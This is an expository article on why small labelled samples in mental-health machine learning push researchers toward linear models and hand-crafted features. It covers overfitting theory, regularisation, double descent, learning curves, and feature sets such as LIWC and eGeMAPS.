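# Small samples in mental-health machine learning: overfitting, linear models and hand-crafted features

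## Mental-health datasets and the models trained on them

Machine learning in mental health fits statistical models to data from people with a known diagnosis or outcome, then uses the models to estimate the same thing for new people. The models may estimate a psychiatric disorder, the severity of symptoms or the response to a treatment from questionnaire answers, health records, brain scans, speech or written text. Many studies have data on a few hundred people or fewer, and researchers have often responded by using linear models and hand-crafted features. A linear model multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. Hand-crafted features are input variables that experts defined in advance, such as a count of negative-emotion words or the volume of a brain region. Researchers often combine the two, but they can also use a linear model on features that a neural network produced,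 or train a neural network on expert-defined scores.

### One task from recruitment to output

Many groups have trained models on the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus–Wizard of Oz (DAIC-WOZ). Maran, Braquehais and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression*, found that 35 of the 105 speech studies they reviewed used it. The corpus holds 189 interviews with volunteers, conducted by a virtual interviewer named Ellie. The volunteers filled in the PHQ-8 rather than receiving a formal clinical diagnosis. This eight-question form covers recent depressive symptoms and is scored from 0 to 24, and researchers usually count 10 or more as depression.

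The corpus supplies audio, transcripts and numerical descriptions of facial movement. Researchers turn these into features, so that each interview becomes one row of numbers. The columns might include the speaker's pitch range, the average length of pauses and the share of words such as "I" and "me". Experts choose these features because of earlier findings, cited by Song, Huo and colleagues (2025) in *Automatic Depression Assessment using Machine Learning*, that depressed people speak with a narrower pitch range, pause for longer and refer to themselves more often. With audio, the number of features measured on each person, *p*, can easily exceed the number of people in the training data, *n*.

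For each row, a classification model returns a score or probability, which a threshold turns into "depressed" or "not depressed", and a regression model returns an estimate of the questionnaire score itself. *Multimodal AI-based systems in major depressive disorder*, a 2026 review by Crema, De Francesco and colleagues, reports that Rohanian and colleagues used regression on this corpus in 2019 with an average error of 3.61 points. The review covers 40 studies that combined at least two kinds of data. Nineteen separated depressed people from healthy controls, while only seven predicted the outcome of a treatment and three the later course of the illness. Much of this literature therefore addresses a question that clinics seldom face, since few of the people who come to a psychiatric clinic resemble healthy controls.

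### Who supplies the label

The label is what the model learns to reproduce, and its source varies greatly with the type of data. Most brain-imaging studies rely on clinicians. For their review, *Sampling inequalities affect generalization of neuroimaging-based diagnostic classifiers in psychiatry*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023) required a diagnosis by qualified staff and still found 476 studies. Speech researchers tend to use questionnaires. Maran and colleagues counted 51 of 105 studies that used the PHQ-8 or PHQ-9 and 23 that used the Beck Depression Inventory, while 10 used formal diagnostic criteria.

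Social-media research is the furthest removed from clinical practice. *Mental Health Risk Detection From Social Media Text Data* (He, He and Liu, 2026) reviewed 136 studies, of which 104 took their labels from the platform, using membership of a depression forum, a hashtag, or a user's own statement about their health. Seven used questionnaires and six used clinical or administrative records. A model that does well on forum-membership labels can tell members of one forum from members of another, but this does not show that it can recognise depression.

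Clinicians' labels contain errors too. Maran and colleagues point to the field trials of the current American diagnostic manual, in which clinicians agreed poorly on who had major depressive disorder.

### Why labelled samples stay small

Diagnostic interviews require trained people, who are scarce. Maran and colleagues cite figures of roughly nine psychiatrists per 100,000 people in developed countries, but only one per ten million in some poorer countries. Random sampling also finds few cases. About 3.8% of the world's population has depression, so a random sample of 1,000 people would contain roughly 38 cases, and far fewer of a rarer disorder. Researchers therefore recruit patients through clinics, but narrow diagnostic groups remain very small. One study in the review by Crema and colleagues compared 14 people with depression and 19 with generalised anxiety disorder. The outcomes being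 predicted can also be rare. An August 2026 review, *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder*, found some risk of bias in the analysis of all 23 prediction studies it assessed, mainly because they fitted complex models to few people and few events.

Brain scans add the cost of the machine, its maintenance, long sessions and specialist technicians. Privacy also stops groups from pooling their data. In *Natural Language Processing Applied to Psychiatric Clinical Notes*, Rao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the data in 101 studies to 42 medical institutions and one public database. Chen and colleagues examined 476 brain-imaging studies. Researchers claimed to make their data available in 91 of these, but the reviewers could access the data for only 14.

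As a result, researchers heavily reuse the few open datasets. About 31% of the brain-imaging studies used open datasets, and a third of the speech studies used a single one, DAIC-WOZ. Fifty papers on its 189 interviews provide much weaker evidence than fifty papers that each study different people.

Samples get larger quickly when labels are easy to obtain. A March 2026 review, *Machine learning in the analysis of mental health at work*, covers research that relies mostly on questionnaires and reports a median of 871 participants. A few very large studies raised the mean to 82,195. *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder* (2026) shows a similar spread in sample sizes in research on choosing between antidepressants.

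| Type of data | Size of study | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 73% of studies under 200 people | Chen and colleagues |
| Combined data, depressed versus healthy | 50 to 2,097 people; median about 146 | Crema and colleagues |
| Speech | 14 to 9,337 people; mean 445 | Maran and colleagues |
| Antidepressant selection | 49 to 77,226 people | *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection* |
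| Mental health at work | 42 to 5.8 million people; median 871 | *Machine learning in the analysis of mental health at work* |
| Clinical notes | From 20 cases to 448,788 patients in selected examples | Rao and colleagues |
| Social-media text | About 300 to hundreds of millions of items | He and colleagues |

The last row often counts posts rather than people, and one person can write thousands of posts. Small samples are therefore most a problem for scans, recorded interviews and treatment trials. They are much less of a problem for health records, where the label is a by-product of care.

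### The main kinds of model

A linear model computes a score of the form *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₚ*x*ₚ, where each *x* is a feature, each *w* is its weight and *b* is a constant. Fitting the model means choosing weights that reproduce the labels in the training data. Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks them all. The lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values, which sets many of them to exactly zero and so removes those features from the model. The elastic net combines both penalties. Logistic regression uses a curve to convert the score into a probability, and it can be fitted with any of these penalties.

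A linear model misses interactions between features unless a researcher adds them explicitly, a limitation that *Personalized Treatment Selection for Digital Eating Disorder Interventions* (2026) notes for the elastic net. For example, if poor sleep predicted relapse only in younger patients, a researcher would have to add a feature combining sleep and age.

A support vector machine (SVM) can be linear or nonlinear. It separates two groups with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The boundary's shape depends on the kernel, the function used to compare two people. With a linear kernel, the boundary is flat and the model is a penalised weighted sum like the others. With other kernels, the boundary can curve, and the model is no longer linear in the original features.

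Tree ensembles are nonlinear models that combine many decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. A random forest averages trees grown on different random draws of the data, while gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. Both usually take hand-crafted features, so a study can use such features without using a linear model.

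A deep network passes its input through several trained nonlinear layers. It can learn its own features from a raw recording, scan or text. It may also be pretrained on other data, which changes the number of patients needed for training.

### Testing a model

Any of these models can overfit, which means fitting chance patterns in the training data that do not recur in new people. With 189 interviewees and several hundred acoustic features, some feature will separate the depressed interviewees from the rest by chance. More flexible models can fit more of these chance patterns.

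Researchers therefore test a model on people whose data were not used to train it. The simplest way is to split the dataset once into training and test data, while cross-validation repeats the split. For five-fold cross-validation on DAIC-WOZ, a researcher would divide the interviews into five groups of about 38, train on four groups, test on the fifth, and rotate until every group had been used for testing. Non-depressed participants outnumber depressed ones by about four to one in this corpus, so each test group would contain around eight depressed people, and missing one more of them would lower the measured detection rate by about 12 percentage points. Leave-one-out cross-validation is the extreme case, in which each test group is a single person. External validation is a harder test because it uses people from another study, clinic or period. The review *Clinical prediction models in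 psychiatry* (2022) found that only one-fifth of 308 models had been externally validated.

Plain accuracy misleads when the groups differ in size. On DAIC-WOZ, a rule that called everybody "not depressed" would be right about 80% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy among cases and the accuracy among non-cases, would be 50%, which is chance. In a 2018 brain-scan study by Yang and colleagues, which Crema and colleagues tabulate, the model reached 75% accuracy on an external sample of 83 depressed people and 25 controls, where calling everyone depressed would have scored 77%. The model correctly classified 88% of the patients but only 32% of the controls, for a balanced accuracy of 60%.

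The other common measure, the AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that the model ranks a random case above a random non-case. It does not depend on a threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.75 means that the model ranks the case higher in three out of four pairs of a case and a non-case.

### Which methods researchers use

The SVM is the most common method in several parts of the field. Maran and colleagues counted it in 43 of 105 speech studies, compared with 15 for convolutional networks (deep networks that scan an image or sound for local patterns) and 14 for logistic regression. Cruz-Gonzalez, He and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, list 15 diagnostic studies that used an SVM and 13 that used a random forest. Crema and colleagues call the SVM the most prevalent method for telling depressed people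 from healthy ones. Across all 40 studies in their review, the tables list it in 15, and three of those also tried other classifiers.

The review's tables do not give the kernels, so it is impossible to tell how many of those 15 SVMs were linear. The same tables list few methods that are linear by definition. These include a regression on clinical and genetic predictors of therapy outcome, and an elastic net that one group ran alongside four other methods. At least a dozen studies used neural networks of some kind.

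The SVM accounts for about two-fifths of studies in both reviews, so "dominant" is too strong a word even for the SVM as a whole. Its lead also depends on how one groups the methods. Maran and colleagues list six kinds of neural network separately, and together these have 39 entries, compared with 43 for the SVM, though a study that tried several methods counts more than once.

The ranking of models differs in other areas. *Machine learning for immune biomarkers in severe mental illness* (2026) found random forests most often, in 17 studies, compared with 12 for SVMs and 7 for elastic-net logistic regression. In psychiatric brain imaging, Chen and colleagues put the ratio of deep or heavily parameterised models to "shallow" ones at zero in 2012 and 32% in 2020. Simpler models were still in the majority when that count ended in 2021. Traditional methods still lead on social-media text, according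 to He and colleagues, with SVMs and random forests the most frequent, though deep networks are spreading. In dementia research, a neighbouring field that shares much of the same imaging, convolutional networks have already overtaken SVMs. *Machine Learning in Dementia Research* (2026) found them in 26.0% of studies and SVMs in 16.4%.

The evidence that hand-crafted inputs dominate is stronger. Of the 101 studies of psychiatric notes that Rao and colleagues reviewed, 36 used hand-written rules, 34 combined rules with machine learning, and 10 used traditional machine learning, which relied heavily on engineered features. Only 21 used deep networks or large language models. Most studies in alcohol research also reduced the raw data to summary measurements before applying conventional methods, according to *Leveraging Machine Learning to Advance Alcohol Research* (2026). Expert-designed inputs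 are thus common across the field, including in many studies that predict with a random forest or a set of rules.

These counts do not show that the common methods predict better. Crema and colleagues attribute the SVM's popularity to its needing only tens or a few hundred samples, while deep learning typically needs tens of thousands. They offer this as a rule of thumb, but one attention-based network in their tables was trained on 56 people. The reviews also disagree about whether deep networks perform better. When Maran and colleagues compared the best accuracy each study reported, convolutional and other deep networks generally beat the more popular SVM, but the difference between algorithms was not significant for the lowest accuracies. In the treatment-outcome studies that Crema and colleagues reviewed, deep models did not do substantially better than traditional ones.

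## Why flexible models overfit small samples

A model trained on 150 patients depends partly on which 150 people took part. Training it on another 150 would produce different weights and different predictions for the same new patient. Flexible models usually vary more from sample to sample than simple ones, which is the main statistical argument for simple models in small studies.

### Bias, variance and noise

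Suppose a researcher wants to predict a depression score *y* from features *x*. Let *f*(*x*) be the average score of all people with those features, and let *ε* be one person's departure from that average, so that *y* = *f*(*x*) + *ε*. The departures have mean zero and variance σ². Let *g*(*x*) be the prediction of a model trained on one random sample, and *ḡ*(*x*) the average of such predictions over many samples of the same size. For a new person, the error splits into three parts:

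*y* − *g* = *ε* + (*f* − *ḡ*) + (*ḡ* − *g*)

The next step is to square both sides and average over new people and training samples. The cross-products disappear, because a new person's *ε* has nothing to do with the training sample and because the deviations of *g* from its own average cancel out. This leaves:

expected squared error = σ² + (*f* − *ḡ*)² + average of (*g* − *ḡ*)²

The term σ² is noise, which no model using the same features can remove. In mental health it includes errors in the label, such as those from a questionnaire filled in on an unusually bad day. The term (*f* − *ḡ*)² is the squared bias, the error that would remain after averaging the model's predictions over endless samples. A linear model has bias if the outcome depends on an interaction that isn't included as a feature, such as the earlier one between sleep and age. The last term is the variance, which comes from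 who happened to be in the sample.

More flexible models tend to have less bias and more variance. Koppe, Meyer-Lindenberg and Durstewitz (2020) explain in *Deep learning for small and big data in psychiatry* that a larger sample reduces the variance, so the best compromise between bias and variance shifts towards more complex models. They add that for most machine-learning models nobody can calculate the sample size needed for a given error. Linear regression is an exception, and it shows how quickly variance can grow.

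### The cost of each extra feature

Least squares is linear regression without a penalty. It chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors in the training data. If the true relationship is linear and the features follow a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution, its bias is zero and its expected error above the noise is exactly:

excess error = σ² × *p* / (*n* − *p* − 1)

*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives a short proof. If **X** is the table of training features, with one row per person, then for a given **X** the errors in the estimated weights have covariance σ²(**X**ᵀ**X**)⁻¹. Averaged over random samples, (**X**ᵀ**X**)⁻¹ equals the inverse of the features' true covariance divided by *n* − *p* − 1. A new person's features are drawn with that same true covariance, which cancels the inverse, so each of the *p* features adds σ²/(*n* − *p*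 − 1) to the expected squared error.

With 150 people and 10 features, the excess is 10/139, or about 7% of the noise variance. With 100 features, it is 100/49, or 204%, and with 140 features it is more than 15 times the noise variance. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4 points on a depression scale, going from 10 to 100 features raises the root-mean-square error from 4.1 points to 7.0, even if all 100 features are relevant.

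A researcher could instead ignore the features and predict the average score for everybody. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that, in large samples, least squares predicts better than this only if *p*/*n* is smaller than the population *R*², the share of the outcome's variance that the features explain in the population. If the features explain 10% of the variance, the study needs more than ten people per feature to improve on the average.

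Real data are usually less favourable than Gaussian features, which are almost the easiest case according to *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019). Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, shows why skewed features are harder. A few people with extreme values strongly influence the weights, and the model predicts badly for those same people when they are left out of training. When influence is spread evenly across 100 people and there are 10 features, her formula implies that least squares needs an *R*² of at least about 12% to predict as well as the average does. This minimum rises to about 15% at the level of unevenness she found for skewed features, and to 19% for features that were both skewed and correlated. Word counts are often skewed, since most people use a given word rarely and a few use it very often. Tipton notes that transforming the features can often recover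 part of the loss.

### When a linear rule can fit any labels

Classification has a similar limit, which Thomas Cover published in 1965. Imagine *n* people as points in a space with one dimension per feature, and give each person one of two labels. There are 2ⁿ ways to assign the labels. Cover's theorem counts how many of these a flat boundary through the origin can separate without a single mistake:

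*C*(*n*, *p*) = 2 × [ (*n*−1 choose 0) + (*n*−1 choose 1) + … + (*n*−1 choose *p*−1) ]

The points must be in general position, meaning that no set of *p* or fewer is linearly dependent. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one person at a time. If a boundary that produces a given labelling of the existing people can pass through the new person's point, a slight shift can put the new person on either side, so that labelling becomes two. Otherwise it remains one. Forcing the boundary through a point removes one dimension, so *C*(*n*, *p*−1) of the old labellings become two, which gives *C*(*n*+1, *p*) = *C*(*n*, *p*) + *C*(*n*, *p*−1).

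Once *p* reaches *n*, the sum includes every term and equals 2ⁿ, so a linear rule can reproduce any labels, including labels assigned by tossing a coin. A constant in the model counts as one dimension, so *n* − 1 features are enough. A perfect fit to random labels becomes likely well before that point. For 150 people with coin-toss labels, a rule with 10 weights has essentially no chance of a perfect fit, but the chance is exactly one half with 75 weights and above 99.99% with 100.

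A model that fits its training data perfectly may also be a poor guide to new people. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, called a new case ambiguous if two boundaries that both fit the training data perfectly would classify it differently. By his formula, if a flat boundary can separate 150 people with random labels, a new person is ambiguous about 7% of the time with 10 features and almost always with 100. These figures describe a worst case, because real diagnoses are not random and Cover did not account for how cases cluster together. They still show that an unpenalised linear model can overfit as thoroughly as a neural network.

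Even ordinary logistic regression fails when the two groups are perfectly separable. Hastie (2020) explains in *Ridge Regularization* that some of its weights become infinite, because larger weights always improve the fit slightly. A small penalty on large weights prevents this.

### How ridge and lasso reduce variance

Ridge regression chooses the weights *w* that minimise:

sum of squared errors + λ × (*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*ₚ²)

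The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives least squares. The penalty's effect is easier to see after replacing the features with their principal components. These are uncorrelated combinations of the features, ordered by how much people differ on them. Let *d*² be the sum of squares of the training data along one component. A large *d*² means that people are well spread out along that component, so the data give a precise estimate of its weight.

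Least squares estimates the weight of each component with variance σ²/*d*². Ridge multiplies the least-squares estimate by *d*²/(*d*² + λ), which reduces the variance to σ²*d*²/(*d*² + λ)². It also biases the weight towards zero by a fraction λ/(*d*² + λ) of its true value. Take λ = 10 and two components, with *d*² = 100 and *d*² = 1:

| | Component with *d*² = 100 | Component with *d*² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
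| Ridge multiplies the weight by | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Variance under least squares | 0.01σ² | 1.00σ² |
| Variance under ridge | 0.008σ² | 0.008σ² |
| Share of the true weight lost to bias | 9% | 91% |

Ridge barely changes the coefficient for the well-measured component but shrinks the coefficient for the poorly measured one most of the way to zero. Least squares would mostly have fitted noise there. This shrinkage works well if the outcome depends mainly on components along which people differ widely, but poorly if the clinically important difference is small and lies along a component on which people differ little.

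Adding up the multipliers gives ridge's effective number of parameters, the sum of *d*²/(*d*² + λ) over all components. *Degrees of Freedom* (2023) explains that this sum equals *p* for least squares and falls as λ rises. For example, a dataset might have 150 people and 100 standardised features, with ten components at *d*² = 1,050 and ninety at *d*² = 50. With λ = 200, the ten strong components contribute 0.84 each and the ninety weak ones 0.2 each. The model still has 100 weights, but only about 26 effective parameters. Averaged over the people in the training data, the variance of its predictions is 7% of the noise variance, compared with 67% for least squares.

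If the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the lasso's penalty moves every least-squares weight towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. A shift of 0.1 turns weights of 0.5, 0.15 and 0.05 into 0.4, 0.05 and 0. The lasso thus lowers variance by shrinking weights and by dropping the features whose weights reach zero.

Hastie describes ridge as suited to outcomes that depend on many features and the lasso to outcomes that depend on few. He adds that synonyms cause trouble for methods that select features from text. If "sad" and "unhappy" carry the same information, the lasso may keep one and drop the other, while ridge shares the weight between them. In a Bayesian reading of ridge, the best penalty strength λ is the noise variance divided by the expected variance of the true weights. The penalty should therefore be stronger when outcomes are noisier or effects are weaker,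 and psychiatric data often have both noisy outcomes and weak effects.

Researchers normally choose λ by cross-validation. For ridge, Hastie, Montanari and their co-authors proved that in large samples this works as well as knowing the best value in advance. Tipton's main example of a penalty's effect is a 2020 study in which Stachl and colleagues predicted personality from 1,821 measures of smartphone behaviour in 624 people. Using her formulas, she found that least squares could not be expected to predict better than the average score, while ridge could.

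### Why counting weights is not enough

Dividing the brain into 100 regions gives 4,950 pairwise correlations in activity, so a model that takes a brain scan as input can have around 5,000 inputs. Logistic regression on 5,000 inputs has 5,001 weights, including the constant. A neural network whose first layer has 256 units has about 1.28 million weights (256 × 5,001) in that layer alone. The network can also represent far more relationships, including every one that logistic regression can.

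With 150 people, the number of weights in each model is only a rough guide to overfitting. Both models have more than enough weights to fit any set of labels, so overfitting depends on which of the many perfect or near-perfect fits the training procedure selects. Ridge regression on 5,000 inputs has at most 150 effective parameters, because data from 150 people can vary in at most 150 directions. The network's effective complexity may also be far lower than its 1.28 million weights suggest.

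Textbooks draw test error as a U-shaped curve, falling as a model becomes more flexible and then rising as it overfits. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) proposed that error peaks roughly where the model first becomes able to fit the training data perfectly, then falls again as the model grows, a pattern known as "double descent". Linear regression shows the same pattern. When *p* exceeds *n*, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the usual choice is the minimum-norm fit, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Near *p* = *n*, there is little freedom in choosing the weights, and they have to be huge to pass through every noisy data point. With many more features, the model can fit the same points using many small weights.

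Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the exact error for Gaussian features on both sides of the peak. If the features are uncorrelated and together carry a signal of variance *r*², the excess error of the minimum-norm fit for *p* ≥ *n* + 2 is:

excess error = *r*² × (1 − *n*/*p*) + σ² × *n* / (*p* − *n* − 1)

The first term, bias, grows and the second, variance, shrinks as the same signal spreads over more features than can be estimated from 150 people. The table applies the formulas to a sample of that size and shows the excess error as a percentage of the noise variance. The weak signal explains 20% of the outcome's variance and the strong signal 83%.

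| Number of features | Weak signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|
| None (predict the average) | 25% | 500% |
| 10 | 7% | 7% |
| 100 | 204% | 204% |
| 150 | infinite | infinite |
| 300 | 113% | 351% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 443% |
| 5,000 | 27% | 488% |

With the weak signal, the second descent brings the error back down towards that of predicting the average but never below it. Hastie, Montanari and their co-authors proved that, for uncorrelated features, this always happens in large samples when the signal variance is no greater than the noise variance, meaning the features explain at most half of the variance in the outcome. Few psychiatric predictors come close to explaining half. In the smartphone study, the correlations between predicted and actual personality scores were 0.20 to 0.40, which correspond to 4–16% of the variance. The limits of the design may have lowered those figures, but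 even 16% is far below the 50% threshold.

The table assumes that every feature is equally useful. When Belkin and colleagues instead added features in order of their true importance, the error was lowest at some *p* no larger than *n*. By contrast, they note that using all the features can be best when there are many weak ones that nobody knows how to rank and the signal is strong enough. If an expert can identify the most useful features in advance, there is therefore much less reason to add features beyond the peak.

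It is also doubtful that double descent contradicts the older theory. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) re-examined the original experiments on trees, boosting and linear regression. The tree experiment added parameters first by enlarging a single tree and then by averaging more trees. Enlarging the tree raised the variance, averaging lowered it, and switching from one to the other earlier moved the peak. Plotting error against the effective number of parameters used for unseen cases restored the U-shape. The paper did not study deep networks, so this explanation may not apply to them.

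### Implicit regularisation and benign overfitting

Large networks can predict well after fitting their training data perfectly, partly because training favours some solutions over others without any explicit penalty, an effect called implicit regularisation. Most networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. In linear regression, each adjustment is a weighted sum of the feature values of the people in the training data. Weights that start at zero therefore never move in a direction in which the training data do not vary, and they end at the minimum-norm fit.

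Stopping gradient descent early also regularises a model. Gradient descent fits the well-measured components first, so stopping before it fits the poorly measured ones gives a result close to ridge regression. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, also resembles ridge. Hastie shows that dropout and ridge give the same solution on average for linear regression on standardised features.

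These results apply less directly to deep networks. Hastie, Montanari and their co-authors note that the link holds when training barely changes the network's weights, and that a network that learns its own features could behave quite differently. Their results also don't justify relying on implicit regularisation alone. With uncorrelated features, ridge with a well-chosen penalty beat the minimum-norm fit at every ratio of features to people and every signal strength. In one of Hastie's simulations, with 100 training cases, the minimum-norm fit's test error rose to around 2,000 near the peak, while tuned ridge's error stayed almost flat.

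A perfect fit to noisy labels sometimes does little harm, which theorists call benign overfitting. The best-understood case is linear regression in which a few strong components carry the signal and the number of weak components is very large relative to *n*. The model uses the strong components to predict and the weak ones to fit the noise, which is spread across so many components that it hardly changes the prediction for a new person. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) gives precise conditions on the components' variances for this to happen.

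In some psychiatric data, many features, such as hundreds of brain measurements, might roughly reflect a handful of underlying factors. Hastie, Montanari and their co-authors analysed such a case and found that error kept falling as they added features, because each one gave a little more information about the factors. With enough features, the best ridge penalty was zero. But the curve they plot for this case assumes that the outcome has no noise of its own.

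Benign overfitting is a weak justification for training a large model on a small clinical sample for two further reasons. It generally fails when the true relationship is not linear in the features, even if the components have the right variances, according to *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022). Most psychiatric studies also classify people, and benign overfitting is much less well understood for classification than for regression, according to *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025).

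Hastie observes that deep learning dominates where the signal is strong relative to the noise, as in image classification. Clinicians often disagree about who has major depression, far more than people disagree about whether a photograph shows a dog. Support vector machines also often work very well when the groups hardly overlap, but when the groups do overlap, researchers need to tune how heavily the model penalises mistakes.

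### Why learning curves cross

A learning curve plots a model's performance on unseen data against the size of its training sample, *n*. As *n* grows, variance shrinks towards zero but a linear model's bias remains, so the linear model's error levels off above the noise. A more flexible model has more variance at small *n*, but its error can level off lower. The two curves cross where the linear model's extra bias equals the flexible model's extra variance.

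Suppose a linear model uses 10 features and a more flexible one adds all 45 products of two features, for 55 in total. Suppose also that these interactions account for a part of the outcome worth 5% of the noise variance. The linear model cannot represent that part, so it acts as bias and as a little extra noise during fitting. Treating the products as if they were further Gaussian features, the least-squares formula gives these excess errors as a share of the noise variance:

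| People in training | 10 features | 10 features and 45 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 13% | 59% |
| 500 | 7.1% | 12.4% |
| 1,000 | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| 5,000 | 5.2% | 1.1% |

The curves cross at about 950 people. If the interactions accounted for variance equal to 20% of the noise variance, the curves would cross at about 280 people, and if it were only 1%, at about 4,600. The sample size at which flexible models become worthwhile therefore depends on how much nonlinear structure the outcome has, which researchers seldom know beforehand, and on how well they regularise the flexible model. If the true relationship is almost linear, the curves may not cross at any sample size a clinic could reach.

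*Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression* (Perlich, Provost and Simonoff, 2003) compared the two methods across many datasets and found that logistic regression did better with smaller training sets and trees with larger ones. The learning curves often crossed within a single dataset, so a comparison at one sample size could not show which method suited the problem. Learning curves measured on psychiatric data, from questionnaires to brain scans, are needed to show where they cross for those data.

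Learning curves can also depart from what simple theory predicts. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) reviews good evidence for smooth curves that follow a power law or an exponential, but also cases in which more data made performance worse. This can happen with unpenalised least squares. With 100 features and the weak signal from the double-descent example, going from 50 people to 90 raises the excess error from about 1.1 to 10 times the noise variance, because the sample size moves closer to the number of features. At 150 people, the excess error falls to about 2 times the noise variance. A tuned ridge penalty avoids this peak in error.

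A pilot study can therefore lead researchers to choose the wrong model for a larger study. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, includes a test of a common shortcut for choosing a model, which trains many models on a little data, discards the worse half and repeats with more data. The shortcut did much worse among models whose curves often crossed, meaning that their ranking changed with the amount of data, though the gap narrowed when the first round used 59 training cases instead of fewer. A psychiatric study that compares a linear model with a network on 60 patients has the same problem, since the network may do worse than the linear model at that size but better with 2,000 patients.

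Lowering a flexible model's variance without adding much bias reduces the number of patients needed to reach the crossing point. Ways to do this include using a stronger penalty, starting from weights pretrained on other data, and sharing parameters across several prediction tasks.

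## What hand-crafted features contribute and what they cost

Hand-crafted features lower a model's variance. Experts choose them in advance, drawing on earlier research, so a study's own data only have to determine their weights. But the features leave out most of the raw data, and a model trained on them can't recover it.

### Counting words by category

The best-known text features come from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program developed by the psychologist James Pennebaker and his colleagues. *Applying LIWC-22 for computational narrative analysis* dates LIWC's first use to 1992–1994. LIWC-22 has more than 100 word lists, each meant to reflect a psychological or grammatical category. LIWC's *How It Works* explains that the program compares every word in a text with these lists and reports the percentage of words in each category. A word can count in several categories; "celebrate",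 for example, counts toward both positive emotion and achievement.

The invented sentence "I was not happy at work, and I slept little" has ten words. The two uses of "I" give it a score of 20% for first-person singular pronouns, "not" gives it 10% for negations, and "happy" gives it 10% for positive emotion. It scores zero for negative emotion, although the speaker is unhappy. The program also ignores word order, so "I was sad, not happy" and "I was happy, not sad" get the same score in every category.

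The lists build in knowledge of which words belong together. In a sample of 150 people, most emotion words appear in too few transcripts to estimate a weight for each. A category pools these words. Some categories also match earlier findings about depression. Song and colleagues trace depression's link with "I" and "me" to studies of suicidal poets, student essays, Twitter and the Chinese platform Sina.

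*Choosing the Right Words* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013) pointed out that word counts often pick up false signals because words change meaning with context. LIWC counts "mad" as anger, for example, even in "he's mad for her". Its developers reply that a happy writer will usually use other positive words too, so such errors matter less in longer texts. They advise scepticism about texts of fewer than 25 to 50 words. *Psycholinguistic Analyses in Software Engineering Text* (2025), a review of research on programmers' writing, likewise found that a large volume of text can partly make up for LIWC's failure to account for negation.

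But more text helps only if the errors are equally common in both groups. Song and colleagues report that depressed people use more negations. If so, LIWC will misclassify phrases such as "not happy" more often in the people the model is meant to detect.

### Measuring the voice

The extended Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set (eGeMAPS) describes a recording with 88 numbers. It began at a meeting of voice scientists in Geneva in September 2013. In *The Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set (GeMAPS)*, Eyben, Scherer and colleagues (2016) chose measurements that could reflect the effects of emotion on the voice, had often worked in earlier studies, and had a basis in theory.

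The software divides a recording into short overlapping slices and measures 18 properties in each, including pitch, loudness and small irregularities in the vibration of the vocal folds. It then calculates the mean and relative variability of each property over the whole recording, which gives 36 numbers. Pitch and loudness each get eight more summaries, adding 16. Averages over unvoiced stretches add four and measures of timing add six, for a basic set of 62. The extended set adds 26 more, which mainly describe how the sound's energy is spread across frequencies.

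Pitch shows how the set builds in expert knowledge. Instead of the frequency *F* in hertz, it uses semitones above 27.5 Hz:

pitch = 12 × log₂(*F* / 27.5)

Measuring pitch in semitones makes a monotone low voice comparable with a monotone high one, because the ranges 100 to 120 Hz and 200 to 240 Hz both span 3.2 semitones. One of the 88 features is the distance between the 20th and 80th percentiles of pitch, which directly measures the narrow pitch range reported in depression. Another, the average length of unvoiced stretches, approximates the length of pauses.

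The feature set discards the words and most of the order of events. A voice that fades during an interview can have the same averages as one that grows stronger. Eyben and colleagues also left out fine detail in the frequency spectrum because they presumed it reflects what a person says more than how they say it.

Eyben and colleagues argued that very large feature sets encourage overfitting. They compared their own small sets, including eGeMAPS, with five sets of 384 to 6,373 features, using support vector machines to classify emotional speech. Averaged over five databases, eGeMAPS reached a balanced accuracy of 79.7% for telling high from low arousal, compared with 78.0% for the largest set. For positive versus negative emotion, the figures were 66.4% and 67.2%. These averages left out the strongest penalties, under which the small sets did much worse. When the researchers picked the best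 penalty for each set, a larger set did best in 13 of 16 comparisons.

With a suitable penalty, thousands of features did not ruin prediction for new speakers from the same database. Eyben and colleagues cite earlier work in which large feature sets did worse on a different database, but they left testing their own set on a different database to future studies. Their speakers included actors, singers, children and talk-show guests, but no psychiatric patients.

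### Measuring the brain

A structural brain scan stored as a grid of 256 × 256 × 256 one-millimetre cubes holds about 16.8 million values. Software such as FreeSurfer uses the scan to measure the volume of brain regions. It separates brain tissue from the rest of the image, matches it to an atlas of regions that anatomists defined, and adds up the volume of each region. If it assigns 3,500 cubes to the left hippocampus, the feature's value is 3.5 cubic centimetres.

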